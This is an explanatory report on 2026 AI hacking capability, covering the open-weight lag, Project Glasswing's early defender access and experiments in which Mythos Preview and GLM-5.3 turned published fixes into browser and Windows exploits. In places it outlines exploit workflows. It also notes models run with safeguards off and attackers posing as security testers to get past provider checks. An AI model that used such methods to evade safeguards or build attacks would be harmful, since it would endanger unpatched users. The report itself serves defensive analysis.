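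On the open side, the lag depends on whether a few companies publish their models' weights. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay titled "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but in April 2026 the company released Muse Spark only through an API. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on Epoch's index. Twelve days later, Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model, scored 151.6 and was five months behind by Epoch's stricter rule. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the lag that day would have been about two and a half months.

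Other companies have moved both toward and away from openness. Alibaba publishes most of its models but has kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights was short compared with any estimate of the lag.

The companies that now lead in open-weight models have a commercial reason to keep releasing them. In July the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Epoch warns against reading too much into that ranking, since most people who use Claude don't go through OpenRouter. A company could also have less reason to release its weights if its model becomes good enough to sell at frontier prices.

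Going by Raschka's December figures for the best Chinese and American open-weight models, the lag would roughly double if the Chinese developers stopped publishing.

### Running a model at home

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that frontier performance takes 6 to 12 months to reach models that run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500. LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, for example, scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond in July 2025, one point below o1's score from seven months earlier.

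The 6 to 12 months is measured from the closed frontier, so it includes the open-weight lag. That lag was about three months in 2025, so reaching home hardware took another three to nine months. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular tests, so the real delay may be somewhat longer. The estimate is now old, but Epoch's list of its work on open-weight models, which runs to October 2026, contains no newer one.

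The extra delay mostly affects people who can't afford to rent or buy servers, and people who won't rent one because the owner might notice what they are doing or keep records for the police. Someone planning a biological attack alone might well be in that position. An attacker who wants to run thousands of hacking attempts at once would need more than a gaming computer anyway.

If Epoch's estimate of the delay also held for hacking, a home computer could run a model that hacks as well as Mythos Preview between October 2026 and April 2027. This is a weak guess, because the estimate comes mostly from question-and-answer tests and a small model may do much worse on a long attack.

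### Forecasts so far

Anthropic expected many other companies to develop models of Mythos's class within 6 to 12 months, according to the security news site SC Media. Counting from the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, that is October 2026 to April 2027. The first rival arrived sooner, since SC Media reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had beaten Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

Anthropic's forecast didn't separate open-weight models from closed ones. Anthropic's exploit tests suggest that GLM-5.3 is Mythos-class, though Epoch's hacking index leaves this in doubt. If it is, the first open-weight model reached that class in under five months. So the forecast overestimated how long the first rivals would take, and it is too early to tell whether it was right about "many" companies.

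People outside the large developers judged the lag less accurately, with some overestimating it and others underestimating it. Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Mythos at producing working exploits. He was probably right at the time, but Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 the following month. In the same article, Srinivas Mukkamala of the security company Securin said that frontier abilities reach open-weight models in "a few weeks". None of the hacking tests has shown a lag that short.

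Simple trend lines haven't predicted the lag well either. Dborin drew one, without believing it, that put the lag at zero on the day Raschka measured it at 93 days. Under Cloutier and colleagues' halving rule, open models would take about two to three months to catch up after the next major advance, but nobody can check this until that advance happens.

In its longer forecast, from April 2026, Epoch said the gap between American and Chinese models probably wouldn't narrow much for two or three years. Export controls limit Chinese companies' supply of chips, and China can't quickly make enough of its own. Measurements since then are consistent with the forecast, though only a few months of the period have passed.

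Epoch gives more reasons to expect the gap to widen in the next few years than to narrow. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and in November the US government announced further limits on chip sales to China. But Chinese developers can rent or smuggle chips, and China's own chip production should eventually improve. The use of AI in AI research is the least predictable influence. If it begins to speed up that research substantially, the companies that can run the most copies of the best models will gain the most, and the lag could grow even if the difference in compute stays the same.

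## What defenders did with early access

A head start helps only if defenders use it, and 2026 was the first large test of whether they would. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview almost five months before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. The organisations found thousands of serious flaws, but in the early figures repairs lagged far behind discoveries. It is still hard to tell whether the work prevented any attacks.

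### Who got access

Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Twelve launch partners, all based in the United States, could use the model for defensive work on their own software and on open-source software (Mosk 2026, *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*). They were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Palo Alto Networks and Anthropic itself. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other unnamed organisations that maintain critical software. IBM said on 19 May that it had joined. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 unnamed organisations from more than 15 countries.

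Mint's *Can AI find bugs humans can't?* reports that Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its partners, who pay for their own usage once the credits run out. Anthropic also promised $4 million to open-source security organisations.

OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, is open to far more people. It grew out of Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in February and then planned to extend to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Daybreak also includes GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model tuned for security work, and Codex Security, an agent that finds flaws and helps write fixes, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. In August OpenAI brought in more companies, including Accenture, IBM and Sophos. It also gave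 some members GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is less likely to refuse risky tasks, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

Applicants for Daybreak access have to identify themselves and explain what they want the model for. OpenAI doesn't approve everyone, and it considers, among other things, whether an applicant can strengthen security for others. In *Part 1 OpenAI Daybreak Explained*, jakubfras describes separate routes for individuals, organisations and security vendors, and sees the individual route as loosening the model's guardrails. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that its checks won't prevent all misuse. A small closed group like Glasswing's should be easier to police, but it leaves out more defenders.

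Some defenders couldn't have joined Glasswing. Anthropic doesn't serve China or Russia, and since September 2025 it has refused companies with majority Chinese ownership wherever they operate. That rules out Huawei and Lenovo, whose products people use in many countries. Independent researchers who look for flaws in other companies' software and sell their findings got no access either.

### The length of the head start

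The two-week delay that Axios reported puts the release of GLM-5.3's weights at about 28 August. Each group of defenders had a head start that depended on when it got early access.

| Defenders | Access from | Time before GLM-5.3's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Launch partners that tested Mythos Preview early | March 2026 | 5 to 6 months |
| Launch partners, counted from the announcement | 7 April | 4.7 months |
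| IBM | 19 May | 3.3 months |
| About 150 later organisations | 2 June | 2.9 months |
| Z.ai's security partners, using GLM-5.3 itself | 14 August at the earliest | up to 2 weeks |

The March start date is based on Anthropic's launch announcement, where the company said that many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Z.ai's partners had exclusive access only until the weights came out. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the lasting ones at Anthropic and OpenAI.

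All but the last row depend on GLM-5.3 having been as good at hacking as Mythos Preview. The two scored almost the same on Anthropic's exploit tests, but Epoch's hacking index leaves some doubt, and if GLM-5.3 was weaker, the head start lasted beyond August. Z.ai's comparison doesn't settle this, because it used the later and stronger Mythos 5. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that GLM-5.3 scored slightly higher than Mythos 5 at finding flaws but lower at turning them into working attacks. Nobody had independently verified those results. If they are right, by the end of August even Anthropic's newer model had no advantage in finding flaws, though it still had some in building exploits.

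The partners were not the only people finding such flaws. In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the same bugs without Mythos. The security firm Aisle claimed that its own tools beat Mythos in several tests. Measuring the head start from model releases therefore overstates how long other people were unable to find these flaws.

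### What they found

By 22 May, about six weeks after the launch, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Most partners had each found hundreds, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical.

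These figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model. Outsiders can't check most of them yet, because finders customarily keep a flaw secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner. In a separate project, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and six independent security firms did most of the checking of its findings. Of the supposedly serious flaws checked, about 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. If the partners relied on model ratings that were no more accurate, their total of serious flaws would be nearer 6,000 than 10,000.

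Mozilla tried two models in turn on its Firefox browser. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) describe the first attempt, which used the public model Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, they scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of those high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025.

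Mozilla then searched Firefox with an early version of Mythos Preview. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 flaws found in this search. That is twelve times as many as in the first search, though the better model may not account for all of the increase. Mozilla's engineers had been practising since February, and the second search may have covered more of the browser.

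Mozilla thinks results like these could let defenders win outright. Its engineers have found no type of flaw that people can find and Mythos Preview can't. They also haven't seen the model find a flaw that an elite human researcher would have missed, so they doubt that future models will discover wholly new kinds. Mozilla argues that attackers have succeeded by searching for months for a single flaw that a browser's makers overlooked. In its view, because a browser has a finite number of flaws, the makers can find them all once finding flaws takes little effort.

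The weak point is that programmers keep adding code, and with it new flaws. Mozilla acknowledges a version of this problem, warning that software written with AI could become too complicated for people to understand. Mozilla's success also required a team that could set aside other work to fix hundreds of flaws and ship the fixes to users in a normal update.

The same increase appeared later in public records. When a company or researcher publishes a flaw, it normally gets an identifier in a shared list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity entries from 21 notable organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Oracle. These organisations published about 1,550 in June and around 2,500 in July. The June figure was over three times the highest monthly total before the Mythos announcement, about 490.

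Epoch thinks flaws have almost certainly become easier to find, but cautions that more people may also have been looking for them. Release schedules also affect the monthly totals. Oracle, for example, publishes its fixes in quarterly batches. The counts don't show which organisations used Mythos Preview.

### How much they repaired

Anthropic published a figure for repairs from its own scan of open-source projects, but not for the 10,000 flaws its partners found. It says the scan's results suggest that flaws are easy to find but slow to fix.

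| Stage reached by 22 May 2026 | Flaws rated high or critical |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview flagged the flaw | 6,202 |
| Reviewers checked it | 1,752 |
| Reviewers confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| Reviewers agreed that it was high or critical | 1,094 |
| Anthropic reported it to the project | 530 |
| The project fixed it | 75 |

Projects had therefore fixed 14% of the serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them, and about 1% of those the model had flagged. (The 530 include some that Anthropic passed on without review, at the projects' request.)

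The figure is low partly because many projects were still early in the 90 days they normally get to fix a flaw, and Anthropic may have missed some repairs that nobody announced. Anthropic also blames a shortage of people. For each flaw, somebody has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. The project's maintainers, who are often volunteers, then have to design and release a fix. They were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

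Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to fix on average. The true average is probably longer, because the slowest repairs were still unfinished.

Companies fixed flaws much faster when the code was their own. In three weeks, customers of a new Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a public model. These flaws may have been less serious on average. But the companies were faster even with a weaker model, which suggests that repairs elsewhere were slowed by a shortage of people with the time and authority to change the code.

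Better reports can save maintainers some of that time. Mozilla told Ben Asher and colleagues that a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration of the flaw and a suggested fix helped it trust their findings. The researchers also built tools to test whether an AI-written fix removes the flaw and leaves the rest of the program working. They still recommend that a person review each fix as closely as one from any other outside contributor.

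### Firms with and without access

Disclosures might have risen in 2026 even without Glasswing. To estimate what access added, Mosk compared 13 Glasswing firms (the twelve launch partners and IBM) with 267 Chinese technology firms that could not join. The study covers October 2025 to September 2026, six months on either side of the launch.

Let *Nᵢₜ* be the number of flaws in firm *i*'s products that became public in month *t*. The model is

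*log(1 + Nᵢₜ) = αᵢ + δₜ + β Dᵢₜ + εᵢₜ*.

Here *αᵢ* is the firm's usual level and *δₜ* is whatever changed for all firms that month. *Dᵢₜ* is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has access and 0 otherwise, and *εᵢₜ* is the unexplained remainder. Adding 1 to the count keeps months with zero flaws from being dropped. The coefficient *β* measures how much more the Glasswing firms' disclosures grew than the Chinese firms' did. This comparison relies on the assumption that without Glasswing, both groups' disclosures would have grown by the same percentage.

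Mosk estimates *β* at 0.784, an increase of about 120%, or about 36 more flaws per firm each month from a base of 29. The estimate is imprecise because only 13 firms were in the programme, and a method suited to such small groups gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 240%. Flaws that could do a lot of damage increased by about 150%, so trivial bugs don't explain the overall increase.

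Several variations test the result.

| Comparison | Period | Estimated increase |
|---|---|---|
| 267 Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | about 120% |
| 27 better-known Chinese firms | October 2025 to September 2026 | about 90% |
| 267 Chinese firms, allowing Glasswing firms their own trend | January 2024 to September 2026 | about 99% |
| 26 large non-Chinese firms | October 2025 to May 2026 | about 40% |
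| 267 Chinese firms, with a pretend launch in April 2025 | October 2024 to September 2025 | about −3% |

The pretend launch is reassuring because the method correctly found no effect there. The drop to 40% is harder to interpret because it is significant at the usual 5% level by the method for small groups, but not by one standard test.

Much of the difference between the 120% and 40% estimates probably comes from the dates they cover. The 26 firms, which include Oracle, Adobe and Intel, are a better comparison than Chinese router makers because they are more like the Glasswing firms. But Mosk had to stop that comparison in May, before some of the 26 might have gained access, so it covers only the first two months. The estimates against the Chinese firms for the first two months were also only about 27% and 68% above the level two months before access.

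Individual firms show how late the increase came.

| Firm | Group | Flaws a month before the launch | April and May | June to September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Glasswing | 70 | 267 | 671 |
| Microsoft | Glasswing | 100 | 178 | 592 |
| Apple | Glasswing | 56 | 59 | 129 |
| Linux Foundation | Glasswing | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Oracle | Large non-Chinese | 28 | 67 | 719 |
| Cloudflare | Large non-Chinese | 1 | 0 | 1 |
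| Tenda | Chinese | 42 | 49 | 30 |

A delay makes sense if a firm that finds a flaw in April needs until summer to fix and publish it. The delay also makes the cause harder to identify, because other things had changed by then. Oracle, which wasn't a named launch partner, had a larger rise in disclosures than any Glasswing firm. It could have gained access in June or used other tools.

Mosk's comparison counts Cloudflare among the firms without access, but Anthropic describes it as a partner that had found 2,000 bugs by May. Cloudflare's published count barely moved, perhaps because a company can fix software on its own servers without telling anyone, so counting it in the wrong group hardly affects the 40% estimate. But if other unnamed early users are among the 26 and did publish more, 40% is too low. Cloudflare's case also shows that a count of published flaws can miss a lot of defensive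 work.

The most obvious threat to the study is selection. Anthropic picked firms that have large security teams and make some of the world's most widely used software, and these firms might have stepped up their searches in 2026 anyway. Mosk found no significant difference in trend between the two groups before early testing began in March, and the sharp change afterwards fits early access better than a gradual build-up. But the same firms could have happened to start a separate push in spring.

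**Other American models** were also available to the Glasswing firms but not to the Chinese ones. Mosk checked whether the February release of Claude Opus 4.6 explained the increase and still found an effect from Mythos Preview. OpenAI's security models are harder to rule out because Cisco, CrowdStrike and IBM joined both Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak programme, so part of the later increase could be due to Daybreak.

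China's disclosure rules could also distort the comparison. Vendors there must report flaws to a ministry within two days, and researchers can't publish details before a fix exists. If officials had tightened these rules after April, Chinese disclosures would have fallen, making the Glasswing firms look better. But Mosk found that Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch than before. Public data would still miss any flaws that the authorities kept out of every database.

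The best evidence that access itself mattered is the rise in flaws found by the Glasswing firms' own staff. The firms published an average of about 4 such flaws a month before they had Mythos Preview, and about 32 afterwards. But staff finds accounted for only about a third of the total rise, or two fifths on a broader count. Reports from outsiders, who didn't have Mythos Preview, roughly tripled. Many came from people with no credited finds in 2024, perhaps drawn in by better public models and the publicity. The 120% increase is therefore too large to credit entirely to the firms' own use of Mythos Preview.

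### Disclosed flaws and prevented attacks

Publishing more flaws could slow repairs and help attackers. Mosk looked for both effects and found neither, though the data would miss some of the harm.

To measure repair times, the study used flaws reported through the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors and records the date. Glasswing firms didn't become slower than other vendors at fixing these flaws, and the estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Groups that package Linux for users, such as Debian and Red Hat, still shipped half of their fixes for Glasswing firms' flaws within a day of publication.

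This is consistent with the backlog in Anthropic's scan, because both measures count only flaws that have already been fixed and published, which excludes any backlog. The 13 firms published about 470 more flaws a month than they otherwise would have. At that rate, publishing 10,000 would take about 21 months. The comparison is loose, because about 50 partners found the 10,000 flaws and will never publish some of them, but it suggests that firms were finding flaws well before they could deal with them.

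Attacks are a more direct test of whether any of this made people safer. Of the flaws Glasswing firms published each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months of publication, both before and after the launch. The share exploited within a month started at 1.4% and fell by about two thirds relative to Chinese firms. It fell because the Glasswing firms published so many extra flaws that nobody was attacking.

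Prevention should eventually reduce the number of zero-days, flaws that attackers are already using when the vendor discloses them. The Glasswing firms' rate of about four a month didn't change either. An effect could take longer than six months to appear, since attackers had probably prepared many of those exploits before April. With so few cases, the study can rule out a doubling of attacks but could miss a moderate rise or fall.

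So there is no sign that the extra disclosures helped attackers, though whether they stopped any is still unproven. Mosk also couldn't observe when users installed the fixes. The timing matters because attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs, then use that flaw against anyone who hasn't updated.

### Small projects

Most small open-source projects had no access to Mythos Preview, so their maintainers received only its findings. Those findings can still help a good deal. The model found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices. It built an exploit that would let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine, for example to make a fake bank site look legitimate. The project fixed the flaw before Anthropic described it.

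But a small project that receives fifty good reports then has to fix fifty flaws, and at that point money and engineers would help more than another model. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, to help maintainers sort through reports. OpenAI's Patch the Planet, run with the security firm Trail of Bits, helps to fix flaws as well as find them.

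Some help may also have come from researchers whom Glasswing displaced. Mosk followed about 7,200 outside researchers who had been active in 2024. After the launch, those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' software in 2024 reported 57% fewer flaws in it than researchers with no such history, and about two and a half times as many in the software of other non-Chinese vendors. The effect is small. A typical researcher who had worked mostly on Glasswing firms' code reported about one fewer flaw in it every two years, and part of the fall may continue an earlier drift. Even so, researchers are turning to software whose makers lacked the model, and somebody will again have to fix the flaws they report.

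## Experiments on turning published fixes into attacks

The patch gap is the time between a security fix becoming public and users installing it. During that time, anyone can study the fix, work out which flaw it repairs and attack people who haven't updated. Project Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and many of the fixes will be public before users have installed them. Researchers measured the danger in 2026, first with Mythos Preview and then with GLM-5.3. Both models turned published fixes into working exploits within hours or days.

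### How a fix exposes a flaw

An open-source project such as Firefox usually adds a fix to its public code first and sends users the new version days or weeks later. Users then take more time to install it. Microsoft doesn't publish Windows' code, so the gap between a fix becoming public and users installing it starts when the update comes out.

Attackers find the flaw by comparing the program before and after the fix. They have much less to read than someone searching a whole program for an unknown flaw (Hindustan Times, *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook*). The comparison used to be slow work for specialists, which gave everyone else time to update. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's fix, according to *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, an Anthropic study by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026). The study also cites a 2020 analysis by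 the security firm Mandiant, in which 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit.

Organisations need much of that time. They often test an update first in case it crashes something, and many updates require taking a system offline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The median time to finish installing fixes has risen from 32 to 43 days, according to Verizon's annual report on data breaches, as cited in The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*.

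A flaw that no attacker knows about does no harm. Publishing the fix protects everyone who updates and exposes everyone who hasn't, so a rush of newly found flaws can make users less safe for a while. An attacker also needs only one usable fix. If a model can exploit each fix with probability *p*, and *n* fixes are public but not yet installed, the chance that at least one works is

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*.

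A model that can exploit one fix in 18 has a 25% chance of success with 5 fixes to choose from and an 86% chance with 35. This is only an illustration, because real flaws aren't equally hard to exploit, but a sevenfold increase in the number of fixes is realistic. Antipov (2026) reports in *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* that since February Mozilla has shipped more than seven times as many security fixes for Firefox as in the same period of 2025. Mozilla has also sped up its releases, so the number of fixes waiting at any one time has probably grown less than sevenfold.

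### Mythos Preview on Firefox and Windows

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Illinois gave ten models the public descriptions of 15 known flaws in open-source software. GPT-4 exploited 13 of them. The other nine models, including Meta's open-weight Llama 2, exploited none, according to Dark Reading's *GPT-4 Can Exploit Most Vulns Just by Reading Threat Advisories*. The flaws were in targets such as websites and Python packages, which are generally easier to attack than a browser or an operating system.

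Xiao and colleagues tried the harder targets in June 2026. They started with 18 fixes to Firefox's JavaScript engine, all from versions released in February and March. The fixes had been public for a median of 19 days before Mozilla released them to users. For each fix, a model got the changed code, Mozilla's severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the fix, but no internet access. The researchers removed Mozilla's test for the fix, since such a test can show how to trigger the flaw.

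The model first had to crash the old copy without crashing the new one, which showed that it had found the right flaw. Then it had to build an exploit that read a secret from a file the engine shouldn't be able to reach. Each model had three tries per flaw at each stage. In the second stage, every model started from the fastest crash any of them had produced, which gave the weaker models some help.

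The Windows test used 21 January and February fixes to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The models had to work from the finished programs, without the source code. Success meant going from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine, so an attacker would first need an account on it.

| Model | Firefox crashes (of 18) | Firefox exploits | Windows crashes (of 21) | Windows full control |
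|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 14 | 8 | 18 | 8 |
| Opus 4.8 | 11 | 2 | 15 | 0 |

Opus 4.8, a public model the researchers ran with its safeguards off, was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding the flaw and much worse at exploiting it. Mythos Preview finished its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. An attacker who had started when Mozilla published the first of those fixes would have had an exploit 18 days before the repaired version came out.

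These eight exploits wouldn't be enough to take over a Firefox user's computer. Xiao and colleagues attacked the JavaScript engine outside the browser. In Firefox, the engine runs inside a sandbox, a barrier that keeps web pages away from the rest of the computer, and an attacker would need another flaw to escape it.

The Windows exploits cost $15,700 in API charges, or about $2,000 each, and the slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios. Companies update much more slowly. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for them, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of a company's machines, and forces a restart only on day 11.

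Many companies use Microsoft's exploitability ratings to decide which fixes to install first, but those ratings may now be misleading. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Mythos Preview produced crashes for 13 of those 14, and gained full control through one that Microsoft had rated "unlikely".

### GLM-5.3 on six versions of Firefox

On 29 October, Epoch AI published the results of a similar test on GLM-5.3, which nobody can keep away from attackers as Anthropic could with Mythos Preview. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a set-up meant to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources. The researchers tested six successive versions of Firefox, from 156.0 to 158.0.1, covering the period from 17 September to 26 October.

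For each version, the researchers gave GLM-5.3 the browser, a few simple tools and whatever was public on the day of release. They told it to look for fixes that weren't yet in the released version and gave it no further help, according to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026). Mozilla describes such fixes in its public code as ordinary improvements. The model had to work out which changes repaired security flaws, which of those flaws it could use and how to combine them.

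The goal was to build a web page that, as soon as it loaded, would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. Such a page could steal saved passwords or the cookies that keep people logged in to websites. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions within the 48 hours allowed for each, and its fastest success took 12 hours.

Once everything worked, each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000 in API charges, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. A real attacker would have to pay for some of this preparation, but could then reuse it on every new version.

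To attack the most recent Firefox versions, GLM-5.3 needed an unpublished flaw as well as the published fixes. KIberblick reports that the model found this flaw by itself on every attempt. The results for those versions therefore depend on the model's skill at finding new flaws as well as on the patch gap. Epoch reported the flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make similar attacks substantially harder, but they haven't established whether 159.0 can withstand them.

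GLM-5.3 came out before any of the six versions, so its training data probably didn't include most of the fixes. That makes this result more convincing than scores on older, well-known flaws.

Neither Z.ai nor any of the companies hosting the model stopped Ament and colleagues, who described the task as a security exercise but otherwise behaved as an attacker would. An attacker could give the same description, or avoid these companies by running the model on a rented server.

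The same approach failed on Google Chrome, although the researchers spent around $100,000 there too. They think better prompts or a stronger open-weight model might succeed, and mention Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were due out in early November. They therefore don't take the failure as evidence that Chrome is safer. Still, given the similar spending on both browsers, Chrome seems to have been harder for this model with these methods.

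GLM-5.3 may have had particular trouble picking useful fixes out of Chrome's code. One of the two flaws in GLM-5.3-Flash's $20.40 exploit was in Chrome, according to Kumari, but Anthropic's researchers had told the model which flaws to use.

### The restricted model and the downloadable one

The two Firefox experiments look alike but set different tasks.

| | Xiao and colleagues, June 2026 | Ament and colleagues, October 2026 |
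|---|---|---|
| Model | Mythos Preview (restricted) | GLM-5.3 (open-weight) |
| Target | JavaScript engine alone | Whole browser |
| Choice of fix | Researchers supplied one at a time | Model searched the public code |
| Limit per attempt | 3 million tokens per stage | 48 hours |
| Success | 8 of 18 fixes | 6 of 6 versions |

GLM-5.3's perfect score doesn't make it the better model, because it could use any fix that worked, while Mythos Preview had to exploit each particular fix. By the formula above, a model that can exploit 8 fixes in 18 has a 95% chance of being able to exploit at least one out of five. GLM-5.3's task was harder in other ways, because it had to choose the fixes and get past the defences of the whole browser.

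Neither study ran both models on the same test, so the results can't be used to measure the lag in months. They do show that an ability Anthropic was restricting in April was available to anyone by the autumn, in a form that worked against current versions of a major browser. This is consistent with the near-tie between the two models on ExploitBench.

Mozilla has also found signs that GLM-5.3 can use some published fixes to attack flaws that more capable models had found earlier, according to Antipov. Early access to restricted models can therefore help attackers too, because the fix a defender publishes for a deep flaw reveals it to attackers whose own models might never have found it. Users remain exposed until they update. Mozilla still thinks early access was worthwhile, because its engineers could repair many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools.

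### Laboratory exploits and real attacks

Both experiments show that these attacks are possible and give a rough cost for the computing. They can't show how often attackers do the same. Xiao and colleagues point out that a real attack also involves finding targets, delivering the exploit and avoiding detection, all of which take time and money. An attacker using Epoch's web page would have to get people to visit it. Neither study had a security team watching the target, and a company that monitors its network might notice files leaving it.

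Anthropic's choice of flaws also limits how widely its success rates apply. The researchers chose kinds of flaw where a program could easily check whether an attack had worked. The rate of eight out of 18 comes from one part of one browser, and it could be higher or lower for other software.

Attackers have reportedly used the method outside the laboratory. In November, Google reported finding a system on an attacker's server that compared website software before and after fixes, wrote attacks and launched them without a person's approval, according to Hindustan Times. Google also found that attackers had used language models in September to work backwards from fixes for PaperCut, a print-management program, according to Network Security Magazine's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents to Build and Run Exploits*. Neither finding includes a success rate.

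### Ways to shorten the gap

**Releasing updates faster** helps, but not enough to prevent these attacks. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. The six Firefox versions in Epoch's experiment came out over about 40 days, so Mozilla was already releasing almost weekly, and GLM-5.3 succeeded against all of them. It needed at most two days. Even if programmers published fixes evenly through the week and each one went into the next weekly update, five in seven would be public for longer than that before users could get them.

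Getting fixes to users much faster is difficult. Browsers need several days of testing before release, as the Mozilla engineer Bobby Holley explains in the post that Antipov describes, and some users don't install updates straight away. With less testing, more updates would break something, which would give companies another reason to wait.

**Publishing fixes later** would address the part of the gap before the release. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship. Mozilla has resumed withholding the tests for its fixes until the update is out.

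Keeping a fix private until release is difficult for open-source projects, which depend on people being able to see the code. If only a few trusted programmers can see a fix, fewer people can spot a mistake in it, and volunteers who would normally help can't. A small project may have no private place to prepare and test a release. Anyone who builds their own version from the public code also gets the fix later.

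Secrecy may not work for long. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an open-source maintainer whose AI agents found a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about, so a rumour could be as useful to an attacker as the fix. Keeping a flaw secret also assumes that nobody else has found it. In The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, the security researcher Himanshu Anand argues that this assumption no longer holds. A long delay may therefore protect attackers who already know about the flaw.

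Closing the source code wouldn't solve the problem, because attackers can study the compiled program once an update is out. Mythos Preview turned Windows fixes into exploits without access to the source code. Epoch hasn't tested whether open-weight models can do the same, but expects the threat to grow. How long users stay exposed after an update is released depends on how quickly they install it.

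Mozilla's newer idea is to **spread fixes out**. Taking over Firefox normally requires at least two flaws, one to run code in the part that displays web pages and another to escape the sandbox. Mozilla plans to publish fixes for the two kinds of flaw at different times, so that an attacker never has both at once. Epoch recommends something similar.

Attackers would then have to find the other flaw themselves. GLM-5.3 found such a flaw in the most recent versions, so the plan works only if Mozilla has already removed the flaws that such a model can find. Holley says the plan requires coordinating several development processes and that Mozilla doesn't want it to slow repairs. Mozilla hasn't given a date for introducing it.

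**Preventing the flaws** would be a longer-lasting defense. Xiao and colleagues suggest rewriting critical parts of programs in languages such as Rust, which rule out many memory errors, and adding protections that block whole types of exploit. But rewriting old software takes years, and new code can contain other kinds of flaws.

Some projects need help first. The maintainer Schneier quotes works on the programming language OCaml. According to a reader's comment on the post, the maintainer has suggested that large networks that carry web traffic could block known attacks until websites have updated. He also asked Project Glasswing for access to its model.

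Devices that update slowly are more exposed than browsers. KIberblick reports that Epoch is especially worried about routers and phone operating systems, where fixes often take weeks or months to reach users. Industrial controls and medical equipment can take even longer, because their owners may only be able to update them during planned maintenance.

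## Recorded attacks and defences that used open models

Outside the laboratory, attackers have used open-weight models to scan for weak systems, write exploits and run parts of an attack. They chose these models for their low prices and weak safeguards. They have also kept using publicly available closed models, often by posing as security testers. In an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026, investigators couldn't tell which model the attackers had used.

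### Attacks with DeepSeek

Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered the session logs, settings and target lists of an attacker based in Zhuhai, China. The attacker had connected a DeepSeek model to Hermes Agent, free software that lets a language model run commands, and sent it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. The targets were Asian organisations, as Poireault (2026) reported on 31 July in *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*.

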